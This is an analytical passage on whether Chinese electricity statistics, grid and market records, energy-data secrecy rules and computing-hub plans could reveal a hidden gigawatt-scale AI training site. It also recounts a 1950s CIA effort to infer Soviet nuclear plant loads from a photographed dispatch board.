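The broader information sector is large enough to include much of the missing consumption. A China Electricity Council official said that data services used nearly as much electricity in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024. By mid-September, the 2026 total had passed 60 TWh, far above the total for 2024, according to TMTPost's *日均Token调用量实现千倍级增长，今年以来互联网数据服务业用电量超600亿千瓦时* (2026). The 2024 figure was therefore probably between 50 and 60 TWh, so data services added at least 18 TWh in 2025. If the rest of the information sector didn't shrink, the sector's 17 percent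 growth means it used more than 100 TWh in 2024, about twice as much as data services.

The organisations most likely to host a pooled effort are also the most likely to be missing from the series. Peng Cheng Lab's electricity use would probably be counted under scientific research, and China Mobile's under telecommunications, while a newly founded cloud company's would probably be included in the series. An analyst therefore needs to know which kind of organisation holds the electricity account to know which series to watch.

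Ireland publishes a better series. Its statistics office, the CSO, reports the metered consumption of data centres as a separate category, with quarterly figures going back to 2015. Irish data centres used 7.66 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.87 GW, so a new 1.1 GW site would be easy to see in the figures.

The gap in the Chinese series may also widen. The NEA expects computing centres to use 800 TWh by 2030, which means adding an average of about 126 TWh a year, but the monthly series is growing by only about 30 TWh a year. If the forecast is right, a 1.1 GW site's consumption will soon equal about four weeks of ordinary growth across all computing centres.

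### What a 1.1 GW site would do to the figures

If the site were counted in the internet data services series and went from zero to full load at the start of October 2026, it would add 0.82 TWh that month. That is 11 percent of the sector's October 2025 consumption, so the sector's growth rate would have been about 46 percent instead of 34.7 percent. The rate never changed by more than about 6 points between consecutive 2026 releases. An 11-point jump would stand out, and an analyst could reasonably ask what caused it.

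By the same measure, a site that suddenly began drawing less than about 0.6 GW would look like ordinary variation. The 2026 figures show no gigawatt-scale jump, which is fair evidence that no site of that size covered by the series switched on all at once during those months on top of normal growth.

A site would rarely switch on all at once, because chips arrive in batches and take time to install. If the load built up over six months, each month would add less than 2 points to the growth rate. The analyst would have to notice that the rate was falling more slowly than it should, without knowing precisely how fast it should fall. A year after the start, the base for comparison also includes the site, so its effect on the growth rate disappears.

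A pooled effort that took over busy data centres would hardly show in the series. Neither would one that used new chips commercial customers would otherwise have bought, because its load, though new, would replace growth the analyst already expected.

If the grid company instead classes the same site under telecommunications or research, the smallest monthly total that includes it is the one for services as a whole. Services used 171.4 TWh in October 2026, and the site would add half a percentage point to the sector's growth of 6.3 percent. It would add a tenth of a point to national growth, which had swung by almost nine points in a year, so an analyst relying on these statistics would miss it.

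A sharp rise in the internet data services figure is worth investigating, though a commercial park could also cause it. A smooth series is only weak evidence that there is no concentrated AI training.

### Provinces and cities

A new load is easier to detect in a smaller area's statistics because there is less other consumption. Shanghai used 5.3 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and a 1.1 GW site running all year would have added almost 5 points, nearly doubling the city's growth. But the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization didn't issue the report containing the 2025 figure until 26 May 2026, almost five months after the year ended. The NEA, which reports nationally, provides little regional data in the meantime. According to Zhitongcaijing (2026), the only regional detail it gave at a July 2026 press conference was a list of five provinces where consumption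 was growing fast: Tibet, Hainan, Guangxi, Xinjiang and Guangdong.

Figures for data centres in one area are much more revealing.

- **Gui'an New Area**, a development zone in Guizhou with many large data centres, used 3.37 TWh for them in January to October 2026, up 41 percent, according to ITHome. The average load was about 0.46 GW.
- **Zhejiang's** computing centres used 1.53 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, up 26 percent, for an average of 0.71 GW. State Grid's Zhejiang company disclosed the figure, and SMM's *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026) reported it.
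- **Jiangsu** had 106 computing-centre companies that together used more than 1.3 TWh in July 2026, up 31 percent, according to United Daily News' *用電激增原因變了* (2026), citing state television. This is about 1.75 GW. Supercomputing and AI centres accounted for more than 80 percent of it.

The next table shows how many percentage points a 1.1 GW site would add to each growth rate if it ran for the whole period.

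| Figure | Period | Reported growth | Points added by 1.1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | October 2026 | 1.6% | 0.1 |
| All services | October 2026 | 6.3% | 0.5 |
| Shanghai, all users | 2025 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Internet data services, national | October 2026 | 34.7% | 11 |
| Jiangsu computing centres | July 2026 | 31% | about 80 |
| Zhejiang computing centres | First quarter 2026 | 26% | about 200 |
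| Gui'an data centres | January–October 2026 | 41% | about 340 |

The site would be obvious in any of the last three places if the local figure included it. None of the three reports includes its publisher's criteria for what to count. Irregular figures are also hard to compare. In Jiangsu, computing centres used 31 percent more electricity in July, and internet data services used 23 percent more in October. Growth may have slowed, or the two numbers may cover different companies.

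Grid companies and local governments also choose which figures to publish with publicity in mind. They tend to announce fast growth in computing because it reflects well on them, and they are unlikely to announce the consumption of a secret site. A province that publishes no figures may have no large data centres, or its officials may see no reason to publicise them.

Local reports often give computing's share of the growth in consumption instead of an amount, and these shares are easy to misread. In Gui'an, computing accounted for more than 60 percent of the growth in consumption. In Changshu, Jiangsu, it accounted for 49 percent of the increase in load, but computing's peak load was only 200 MW, about 4 percent of the city's.

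The same thing happens nationally. Internet data services made up about 6 percent of the growth in electricity consumption in the first half of 2026 and about 24 percent in September, although the sector was growing more slowly in September than in the spring. Its share rose because the typhoon and other extreme weather had reduced cooling, which left little growth elsewhere. TrendForce's *China* (2026) calls computing the "core engine" of September's growth, which readers could mistake for a sudden surge in AI.

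### How far to trust the figures

The best reason to trust Chinese electricity statistics is that they start with meters and bills. Generators want payment for every kilowatt-hour they sell, and customers don't want to pay for electricity they never received. Output and consumption also have to match, apart from losses, so anyone who falsified one total would need to falsify others.

The national totals roughly pass this test. According to the China Electricity Council's annual report, translated in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and consumed 10.4 trillion. The report counts all generation, so its total is higher than the statistics bureau's. Line losses, which the report puts at 4.23 percent, may explain some of the gap between generation and consumption. But the gap is about 200 TWh, or an average of 23 GW, which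 is enough to hide twenty of the 1.1 GW sites.

The International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts the growth of Chinese demand in 2025 at 5.1 percent, close to the NEA's official 5.0. This is weak confirmation, because the agency presumably relies heavily on Chinese data.

In June 2012 the New York Times quoted power-sector executives who said that local officials had forced plant managers to hide the full slowdown in electricity demand from Beijing, to make their local economies look stronger. A government hiding a training effort would instead want reported consumption to look lower in one place, and it could do this without falsifying meter readings by classifying the site under another industry.

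China's official generation and consumption series differ in coverage and grow at different rates. Generation rose by 1.6 percent in August 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics, while consumption rose by 5 percent, according to Xinhua's *China reports continued steady growth in power use in August* (2025). In March 2026, generation rose by 1.4 percent and consumption by 3.5 percent. The bureau's generation series leaves out rooftop solar panels, which are spreading quickly.

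Independent researchers try to correct for this, with mixed results. In *中国能源与排放趋势*, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (2026) estimated that total generation grew by 9.9 percent in January and February 2026, against an official 4.1 percent for larger producers. The centre assumed that the share of wind and solar power wasted had not risen much. Consumption grew by 6.1 percent in the same two months. The gap between 9.9 and 6.1 percent is roughly 40 GW, so outside estimates of generation are far too imprecise to reveal one missing data centre.

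Revisions add more uncertainty. According to etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026), the NEA put average annual growth in October consumption since 2024 at 6.1 percent. Its own annual rates of 10.4 and 1.6 percent give an average of 5.9 percent. Rounding can't explain the difference, which is about 1 to 4 TWh for the month, more than a 1.1 GW site would use in that time. The NEA has most likely revised an earlier figure.

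The National Bureau of Statistics adjusts its growth rates for industry when the scope of a survey changes or when it removes duplicate data, according to a note to its 2025 figures. If the NEA adjusts the data services series in the same way, the 2025 amounts calculated above are slightly wrong.

Chinese agencies also sometimes stop publishing a series. In August 2023 the statistics bureau suspended the youth unemployment rate, which had just reached a record, and about five months later it resumed publication with a version that excluded students. The NEA could easily drop the internet data services figure, since it highlights whichever sectors are of current interest and has already published this figure without an amount. Its disappearance would be weak evidence of a pooled effort, because the NEA might also drop it if it became embarrassing or if the agency's interest shifted to another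 industry.

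## What dispatch and meter records hold, and who can see them

The companies that run China's grid can identify a large data centre without monthly statistics. Before State Grid could supply a 1 GW site, its engineers would have to design the connection, install the meters and plan for what happens if the site suddenly stops drawing power. Many people inside the company therefore already know what an outside analyst is trying to learn. The analyst's chances of learning it depend on which records the company keeps and who else may see them.

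### Four kinds of record

A grid company has customer meters, substation instruments, dispatch records and, at some points on the network, very fast sensors. The intervals given here are typical of power companies generally, and some may differ in China.

A power company bills a large customer from meters that usually store a reading every 15 minutes. A training site drawing a steady 1 GW would use 250 megawatt-hours (MWh) in each interval, so its record would be a nearly flat line of 96 readings a day. An analyst could use the record to see how large the load was, what day it appeared, and whether it fell at night or on weekends. But a one-second pause in training that cut the load to 20 percent of full power would lower the 15-minute reading by less than 0.1 percent. The site would also have several meters, possibly under different customers' names, so the analyst would have to add up their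 readings.

Instruments at substations measure the power, voltage and current on each line and transformer, and send readings to a control room every few seconds. The lines to the site would together carry about 1 GW, day and night. An instrument that sends a reading every three seconds would record only some of the brief pauses in training, so the record would contain scattered low readings that look like noise.

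The dispatch centre combines the substation readings with the output of power stations to monitor the whole network. Its software checks that the readings are consistent, because the power entering a substation must equal the power leaving it, apart from losses. If someone altered a meter to hide most of a 1 GW load, the customer's bill would no longer match the flow through the transformers supplying the site. The site would also be obvious in the area's total load. In Shanghai, where the average load is about 24 GW, it would add roughly 4 percent.

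The fastest instruments are phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current 25 to 100 times a second and timestamp each reading using satellite signals. Power companies install them mainly at major substations and large power stations. A unit on the line supplying a training site could record the second-by-second rise and fall in power use during training.

| Record | Typical interval | How a 1 GW training site would look |
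|---|---|---|
| Customer meters | 15 minutes | Flat readings that add up to about 250 MWh |
| Substation instruments | A few seconds | A steady flow with scattered low readings |
| Dispatch records | Seconds when live, often 5 or 15 minutes in storage | A step up in the area's load that remains at night |
| Phasor measurement units | 10 to 40 milliseconds | Repeated dips lasting less than a second |

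### What the grid company can't see

Even together, these records would show only electricity use. In Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*, Wang Zesen, a deputy director at the research institute of State Grid's northern Hebei company, says that grid operators can monitor meters and substations but cannot see how computing jobs are running inside data centers. He says grid operators, investors in computing facilities and regulators have not yet settled how to share that information.

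Wang's company has more reason than most to want it, because data centres use more than 10 percent of the electricity in its area, compared with 1.6 percent nationally in 2025. If the engineers there can't tell what the machines are doing, their colleagues in other provinces probably can't either. State Grid could confirm and precisely measure a large new load, but it would have to ask the customer whether the load was AI training and whose project it served.

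A trial in the same area shows how much an operator can measure without this knowledge. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centres freed more than 100 MW within about ten minutes, an average of about 9 MW each, according to Ding Cong, a senior engineer at a Shanghai telecoms design institute, whom Yicai Global also quotes. The meter reading falls whether a centre postpones jobs or switches to its own batteries or generators and carries on computing.

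In the northern Hebei trial, 11 data centres changed their load within the same ten minutes because the grid was short of power. An analyst who didn't know the cause might suspect that they were all working on one training run. More sites will probably change their load together as such schemes spread. In September 2026, two data centres in Wuhan connected 15 MW of flexible demand to a platform that coordinates many small loads as if they were one power station. Before treating a simultaneous change as evidence of pooling, an analyst should check whether the grid operator had requested it.

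### What the electricity market discloses

Participants in China's electricity markets can see far more detail than the published statistics contain. A company selling power for tomorrow needs to know how much was used today and where the network was congested. The National Energy Administration's Basic Rules for Electricity Market Information Disclosure, in force since 31 January 2024, set out who must provide this information and who may see it.

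The rules distinguish between the public, market members and particular members with a business need. Market members include generators, retailers, electricity users, storage operators, the grid companies and the bodies that run the market. The table shows what each group would learn about a data centre that buys its power in the market.

| Information | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Company name, industry, registration date, legal representative and ownership links to other market participants | The public |
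| City, declared transformer capacity, maximum demand and any power plant or storage of its own | Market members |
| Consumption by time of day, metering points, supply contracts, future demand and planned maintenance | Particular members |

Maximum demand is the most useful of these items for finding a large site. In a city with a data-centre cluster, a market member could use public industry classifications to identify the computing companies among the users, then rank them by maximum demand. A 1.1 GW site would be at or near the top of the list. The member would not need estimates from satellite images or national growth rates.

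An owner could make the search harder by dividing the site among several companies, each with its own account. The companies would still have to publish their ownership links if one held more than 25 percent of another, or if the same shareholder held more than half of each of two companies. Companies that cooperated only by contract would have no ownership link to publish. A site might also stay off the list by letting the grid company buy its power, since the rules require only monthly totals for those purchases.

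Each day the dispatch centre must also give market members the previous day's actual load, the power carried between provinces, and the average flow on important lines and transformers. If a transformer feeding a group of data centres carried an extra 1 GW through the night, that would be a very good lead. But the rules don't define "important", and an average doesn't show how the flow varied within the interval.

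Some Chinese markets set a price at each node, a point where power enters or leaves the modelled network. The rules require these markets to give members the price at every node, including the part caused by congestion. A new 1 GW load would raise the local price if the lines to it were full, but might hardly change it if they had spare capacity, so an ordinary local price doesn't rule out a large site.

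The same markets must disclose "node allocation factors" for every two hours. The rules don't explain the term, but it probably means the share of the province's load that the operator assigns to each node. If so, a member could estimate a node's load by multiplying its share by the province's total, so a node with 5 percent of a 20 GW load would be drawing 1 GW. The estimate would be only as accurate as the shares, which may come from the operator's forecast rather than from measurements.

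The records are most detailed in provinces with a spot market, which trades power for the next day and for the next few minutes. Under 2025 draft rules for Gansu, which hosts one of the computing hubs, participants would receive planned generator output and node prices every 15 minutes during the day itself. The draft lists node prices under information for market members and also under information for particular members, so it isn't clear whether every participant would get the full set.

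Practice may also fall short of the national rules. If a region can't provide an item, the companies concerned need only notify the NEA or its local office in writing. Regions without a spot market have more discretion over daily and weekly data.

The rules could matter more to a future inspector than to an analyst today. Members must be able to consult disclosed information for at least two years, and the real-time and metering records must be kept for at least five years, with few exceptions. If China ever agreed to inspections, inspectors could use these archives to measure a site's load long after a training run had ended. The disclosure rules expire in January 2029.

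### What the law withholds

Anyone who consults the disclosure platform must first sign an undertaking that covers confidentiality, and market members may not release information without authority. A power trader in Gansu might be able to identify a large new load in a few hours but have no lawful way to tell a foreign researcher about it.

China added another layer of control in 2026. The NEA's data security measures for the energy industry took effect on 1 July and run for five years, according to SESEC's *China Releases Trial Measures on Data Security Management in the Energy Sector*. As translated by gmt8press, they sort data into three levels:

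- General data is everything that falls outside the two higher levels.
- Important data could directly harm national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaked or altered it.
- Core data is important data with especially wide coverage, high accuracy, large scale or depth, whose misuse could directly affect political security.

The classification depends partly on how precise the data are and how much they cover. Data that affect only one organisation do not usually count as important, so the monthly consumption of an ordinary data centre may well be general data. A file of 15-minute loads at every substation in a province is much more likely to be important or core. On 30 June, the day before the measures took effect, the NEA issued a guide to classifying energy data, according to Trivium China's *State releases new data classifications for energy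 industry* (2026).

An energy company that wants to send important data abroad must first apply for a security assessment. Under the measures, harmless pieces of information can also become a state secret when combined, and secrecy law then applies to the result. Provincial energy departments and the large state energy companies must improve their monitoring of risks from people combining data through public channels. An analyst who locates a load by combining local reports, tender notices and maps is doing something very close to this, and a collaborator inside China could face legal risk for helping.

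The measures bind organisations in the energy industry. A cloud company that reports its own electricity bill to investors may fall outside them, although other secrecy and data laws would still apply. Its reports can therefore contain figures that a grid company would withhold, at least for commercial sites.

Separate National Energy Administration rules cover what electricity suppliers tell the public, and they allow people to apply for information that a supplier hasn't published. The supplier must refuse if the information is a state secret or if releasing it might endanger national, public or economic security or social stability. It must also protect commercial secrets, unless the company concerned agrees to release them or withholding them would seriously affect the public interest. A request for the load of a named data centre would probably be refused on grounds of commercial secrecy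 before anyone considered national security.

Government officials receive much more information. Under the National Energy Administration's rules, grid companies file reports on the structure of the network, the location and capacity of generators, and the operation of transmission corridors. The central government would therefore have little trouble finding a large data centre that a province had failed to mention. Foreign governments and independent researchers would find this much harder.

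Because secrecy is so broad, missing data are poor evidence of a hidden project. A grid company has legal reasons to withhold the load at a substation whether the customer is a video platform, a bank or a state laboratory. An outsider can't ask the grid company whether a leaked file is genuine, but can check it by adding up the short-interval readings and comparing the sum with a published total for the same area and period. This might expose a forgery, unless the forger took care to make the readings match the total.

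### Why modelled load can't fill the gap

Researchers who need hourly electricity load for Chinese provinces often have to reconstruct it. Yi, Luo and colleagues (2026) produced hourly series for 31 provinces from 2015 to 2024 in *Hourly electricity load curve dataset for Chinese provinces derived from meteorological variables*. They note that hourly load data are readily available in Europe and the United States, but that China has no complete public series. Several of them work at a university in Beijing, so the shortage affects researchers inside China too.

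The researchers' main source was a set of load curves for 2018 that the National Development and Reform Commission included in a notice about electricity contracts. The curves showed each province's load over a typical weekday and a typical weekend day, plus its highest and lowest load on every day of the year. The commission published them as images, so the researchers had to use software to convert them into numbers.

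They then estimated how each province's daily consumption responds to the weather. In slightly simplified notation:

$$D_d = B + h\,H_d + c\,C_d + w\,W_d + e_d$$

Here $D_d$ is the electricity used on day $d$, and $B$ is a fixed base. $H_d$ measures how cold the day was, $C_d$ measures how hot it was, and $W_d$ is 1 on weekdays and 0 at weekends. The regression estimates $B$, $h$, $c$ and $w$ for each province. The error, $e_d$, is the part of $D_d$ that these terms don't explain.

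To get hourly figures, Yi and colleagues assumed that the part of the load unrelated to weather follows one 24-hour pattern on every weekday and another on every weekend day. They then added the effect of each hour's weather. For years other than 2018, they scaled the patterns to the province's annual consumption and adjusted the weather effect for the number of air conditioners per household.

This is a reasonable way to study how much generating capacity a province needs in a heat wave, but it can't reveal a new data centre because it has no term for one. If a 1.1 GW site had opened on 1 July 2024 and run at full load until the end of the year, it would have added about 4.9 TWh to the province's annual total. The model would spread that amount over all twelve months as an average of about 0.55 GW, with more during the day than at night. An analyst would see half the load in January, before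 the site had opened, and no step in July.

The model also fits worst in some of the provinces that matter most here because they have computing hubs. It explains only 15 percent of the daily variation in load in Inner Mongolia in 2018, and 8 percent in Ningxia. The typical daily error is 4.8 percent of average load in Inner Mongolia (roughly 1.8 GW) and 5.3 percent in Ningxia (roughly 0.6 GW). The researchers attribute the poor fit to the fact that neither province's load depends much on the weather.

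Measured data from these provinces would be unusually helpful because air conditioning has little effect on demand there, so a permanent 1 GW increase would be easier to detect. Anyone who claims to have found a training site in hourly provincial data should say whether the data are measured or reconstructed, because reconstructed data can't support the claim.

### Reading the Urals grid from a photograph

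Outsiders have sometimes worked out a secret site's power supply without access to the operator's records. In the late 1950s, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did so for Soviet nuclear plants in the Urals. Lowenhaupt (1967) described the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*, published in the agency's then-secret journal, *Studies in Intelligence*.

The analysts wanted power figures because the output of a plant making material for nuclear weapons is proportional to the electricity it consumes. *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account, lists electric power consumption first among the things that photographs of a uranium plant would reveal. The Soviet government knew this too, and it classified the Urals power system, censored articles about it and restricted travel in the area.

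In August 1958, Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, came across a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the dispatch office in Sverdlovsk, with a wall diagram of the region's power stations, lines and substations. The censor had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture.

Reeves began with a long board in one corner that he recognised as the Kama hydroelectric station. He had seen a diagram of its unusual line connections in a Soviet trade journal. From there he could follow known lines to other stations. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators, and tested the guess against two stations that a British delegation had visited in 1957. The delegation had counted five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the number of dots on their boards.

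He filled in the rest from ordinary material. Lowenhaupt lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war, and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from balloons showed the gaps cut through the forest for power lines. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of one line, supposedly to Sverdlovsk, as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from the line's starting point and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.

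By April 1959 he had estimates for three nuclear sites, based on the lines and power stations that supplied them. In July an American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three.

| Site | Reeves's estimate | What the U-2 flight added |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk, uranium enrichment | 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent | The estimate was about 10 percent too high |
| Kyshtym, plutonium production | 150 MW, give or take 30 percent | Nothing, because of cloud |
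| Nizhnyaya Tura, purpose unknown | Up to 100 MW | The substations were as he expected, and the site made and stored nuclear weapons |

The Verkh Neyvinsk estimate is impressive, especially since the load was about the size of the 1.1 GW site used as a test case here. The estimate was within the margin Reeves had given, although the figure it was checked against was also an estimate, made from photographs rather than a meter reading. The Kyshtym figure had no such check. Lowenhaupt worked on the problem himself and was writing about a success for his colleagues, who were less likely to read about photographs that produced no useful result.

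Analysts couldn't tell what a site was for from its power use alone. Reeves could put a rough limit on the load at Nizhnyaya Tura, but the analysts learned the site's purpose only from the aerial photographs. They already knew that the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, so they could estimate its output from its power use.

The work also depended on people who understood how the parts of a grid connect, and it took eight months. A full history of power supply to the Urals sites from 1947 to 1957 took another year and the help of the agency's economists. The economists had been working on the same problem by estimating how much electricity the region generated and subtracting ordinary consumption. Managers had doubted that either method, or even both together, would give reliable figures.

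An analyst studying a Chinese data centre has better satellite images than Reeves had, and can likewise trace power lines, count transformers and compare the result with what local newspapers and engineers publish. Estimating output from the load is harder. An analyst who knows how a uranium plant works can estimate its output from its power supply, but computing capacity also depends heavily on the type of chip.

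## Reading the computing hubs' plans and power allocations

Before a large data centre draws any power, its developer needs land, an energy approval and a grid connection. Chinese governments and grid companies publish far more about these than about meter readings, partly because they want to attract investors. An analyst may therefore learn about a site from plans a year or more before its load could appear in any statistics. But the plans show how much power the authorities have made available to data centres, which can be several times what the data centres use.

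### What hub status brings

The National Energy Administration and three other central bodies set out the rules for the hubs in a 2021 implementation plan. Four of the eight hubs surround large cities: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, which have plentiful renewable energy.

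The plan mostly allocates physical inputs. Provincial governments divide energy quotas (permitted amounts of energy use) among the data-centre clusters, and data centres can buy more from other users. Local authorities must secure land and water. The plan also supports dedicated power lines, direct electricity purchases from generators, and fast network links between the clusters and the main cities.

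The plan does not allocate computing time, so the owner of a data centre in Gansu still decides which customers to serve. The plan does give the four western hubs priority for jobs that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup. It lists AI inference among the tasks that need a fast response but does not mention AI training, so it is very unlikely to have reserved capacity for a training project.

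A 2024 action plan, for which the National Energy Administration shares responsibility with three other agencies, added stricter conditions:

- Data centres in the hubs may have a PUE of no more than 1.2.
- New data centres in the hubs must get over 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, notes that officials have since hardened this from something to "strive" for into something to "ensure".
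- Cities whose existing data centres have filled fewer than half their racks should not, in principle, plan new large ones.
- Large new data centres should go to the hub clusters first. By November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission's policy was that they must do so in principle, according to China Energy News.

The last of these rules weakens any inference from a data centre's location. If national policy directs almost every large data centre to ten clusters, ordinary compliance would produce big new loads in those clusters.

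An analyst can also look for the wind and solar projects a site might use to meet the renewable rule. A 1.1 GW site running all year would need about 7.7 TWh of renewable electricity to reach 80 percent. In Inner Mongolia, a 360 MW wind and solar project built for data centres delivers a little over 0.7 TWh a year, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. At that rate, the site would need about 4 GW of new wind and solar capacity. Such projects should become easier to link to data centres, because a national plan of July 2026 requires developers to plan new data centres together with renewable projects, as DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) reports. But a site can also comply by buying green certificates from generators elsewhere, so it may have no wind or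 solar project nearby.

### Who approves a large site

Local governments draw up the plan for each hub and submit it to the National Development and Reform Commission, the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and the NEA. Individual projects then need an energy review. Inner Mongolia's rules for these reviews, in force since September 2025, forbid companies from starting construction without one and assign reviews according to a project's yearly energy use. The table converts the rules' thresholds from tonnes of standard coal to a constant electrical load.

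| Energy use per year | Equivalent constant load | Who reviews the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 5,000 tonnes | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | County |
| 5,000 to 10,000 tonnes | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | City |
| 10,000 tonnes or more | 9.3 MW or more | Regional government |
| 500,000 tonnes or more, in "key fields" | about 190 MW or more | National Development and Reform Commission |

The last row uses a different conversion, based on the coal a power station would burn to make the electricity (assumed here to be 300 grams per kilowatt-hour). Inner Mongolia's rules let the commission define the key fields. Data centres are probably among them, because The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that large data-centre projects need national approval before construction. A 1.1 GW site would reach almost six times the threshold.

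An energy review is useful evidence because the developer must state how much energy the site will use each year. Officials can order changes if actual use exceeds the approved amount by more than 10 percent, so the approved amount is a rough ceiling. The rules also forbid developers to split a project to avoid review. The region handles applications on an online platform that is supposed to make the process and its results searchable. An approval lapses if construction hasn't begun within two years, so an old approval may be for a site that nobody built.

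The rules exempt projects that involve state secrets from the separate energy report and review, and even from the short declaration that small projects submit. A secret training effort could therefore be legally missing from the records, as could a military communications centre. Analysts can use the reviews to explain known sites, but can't treat the lack of a review as evidence that a site doesn't exist.

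### Four quantities that reports confuse

News reports about the hubs use "capacity" and "power" for four different things.

| Quantity | Meaning | Usual unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power | What a site should draw when complete | MW or GW | DeepSeek's gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia |
| Connected power | What the lines and transformers can deliver | MW or GW | Machang substation, Gui'an, once it opens |
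| Installed computing capacity | Combined peak speed of the chips | Petaflops or exaflops | Qingyang |
| Power drawn | The load at a given time | kW or MW | Zhongwei |

Only the last is a measurement of electricity use. China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026), published on 31 May, reports that the cloud-computing industry in Zhongwei, a small city in Ningxia, had a load of 313.5 MW, double the figure a year earlier. The load has no measurement date and could be a peak or an average. On that figure, the industry added about 157 MW in a year, and a 1.1 GW site would draw three and a half times as much as all of Zhongwei's data centres together.

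If every machine in Zhongwei were a Huawei 910C running at full power, the 313.5 MW load would support about 145,000 H100-equivalents at a PUE of 1.2. The true number must be lower, because the city's data centres also store files and run ordinary servers. Huanqiu reports that six of China's ten largest computing companies had moved into the city's main computing park by the end of April, so the load is probably split among many businesses. The park's new solar plant has a capacity of 500 MW, which exceeds the whole industry's load only because solar panels produce their full output for at most a few hours a day.

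Qingyang, in Gansu, has 11 data centres with more than 140,000 petaflops of computing capacity, according to Tian and Jiang's *When power meets computing*. This can't be compared directly with Zhongwei's 313,500 kilowatts, which is a measure of power. If the petaflops are in 16-bit arithmetic, they equal about 141,000 H100s. Running that much capacity at full power would take around 300 MW with Huawei 910Cs, 140 MW with Nvidia GB200s or 900 MW with H20s. Tian and Jiang mention large clusters of domestic chips, which makes 300 MW the most plausible. If the petaflops are in 8-bit arithmetic, all three power figures halve. The named operators include Kingsoft Cloud, China Telecom and Chindata, which all sell services to customers.

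The 500-kilovolt Machang substation at Gui'an will be able to supply 2 GW, according to People's Daily's *Surging power demand reflects China's robust economic momentum*. That would be more than enough for the 1.1 GW site. However, the project is meant to serve 26 large data centres with nearly 300,000 standard racks, an average of less than 7 kW per rack, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 145 kW. The planners therefore seem to have had mostly ordinary servers in mind, though an operator could use the same supply for fewer, much denser racks.

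Gui'an's data centres draw an average of only about 0.46 GW, so most of the additional 2 GW of supply is for future growth. The project costs 510 million yuan (about $74 million), a small fraction of what 2 GW of AI chips would cost. A grid company that expects growth has good reason to build such a substation early, because it would lose far more than that in business if data centres had to wait for power.

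### How fast the hubs are growing

Electricity use for computing at the eight hubs grew by an average of about 39.5 percent a year over the past three years, according to the National Energy Administration's May 2026 report on AI and energy. The rate was 66.5 percent at the Inner Mongolia hub and 33.3 percent at the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub. If these are compound rates over three full years, consumption rose to 2.7 times its starting level across the eight hubs, 4.6 times in Inner Mongolia and 2.4 times in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei.

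Ordinary growth could account for the overall figure. People's Daily reports that electricity use by internet data services grew by an average of 35.9 percent a year from 2021 to 2025. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of data centres, but the hubs don't seem to have grown much faster than the industry, even though policy was directing new sites to them.

Inner Mongolia did grow much faster, and cheap electricity is a large part of the reason. Computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai, according to a China Mobile manager cited by Global Times. At those prices, a company with a 1.1 GW site would save over 4 billion yuan a year by choosing Inner Mongolia. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in the region by mid-2026.

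Growth rates also don't show how much load the hubs added. At 66.5 percent annual growth, a hub that starts at 0.5 GW adds 0.33 GW in a year, which rules out a new 1.1 GW site unless other loads shrank, while a hub that starts at 2 GW adds 1.33 GW, which could include one. An analyst therefore needs each hub's consumption in terawatt-hours to use the NEA's rates.

Inner Mongolia's installed capacity gives a rough idea of its scale. Yuan and Guo (2026) report in *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* that the region's main cluster, which includes data-centre parks in Hohhot and Ulanqab, had 273,000 petaflops of AI computing in May 2026. That is about 276,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 0.6 GW if all the chips were 910Cs running at full power. A pooled effort with half a million H100-equivalents would need almost twice the AI capacity that officials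 report for the cluster, so it would have to use several hubs or many chips that the official figures leave out.

China is adding capacity so quickly, though, that half a million H100-equivalents no longer stands out in the national total. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports 1,590 exaflops of installed AI computing at the end of 2025, and Xinhua reports 2,185 exaflops for June. The increase equals about 600,000 H100s, or twice all the AI computing installed in Inner Mongolia.

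### Empty racks and speculative plans

Many planned data centres never fill up. *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (The Strategist, 2026) describes how local officials have promoted them to raise investment and economic output. Shaanxi, which isn't a hub, built 22 large data centres, partly in the hope of becoming one. Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI and computing. The scramble has since spread to towns and counties, which are winning investment from some major cities, according to *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026).

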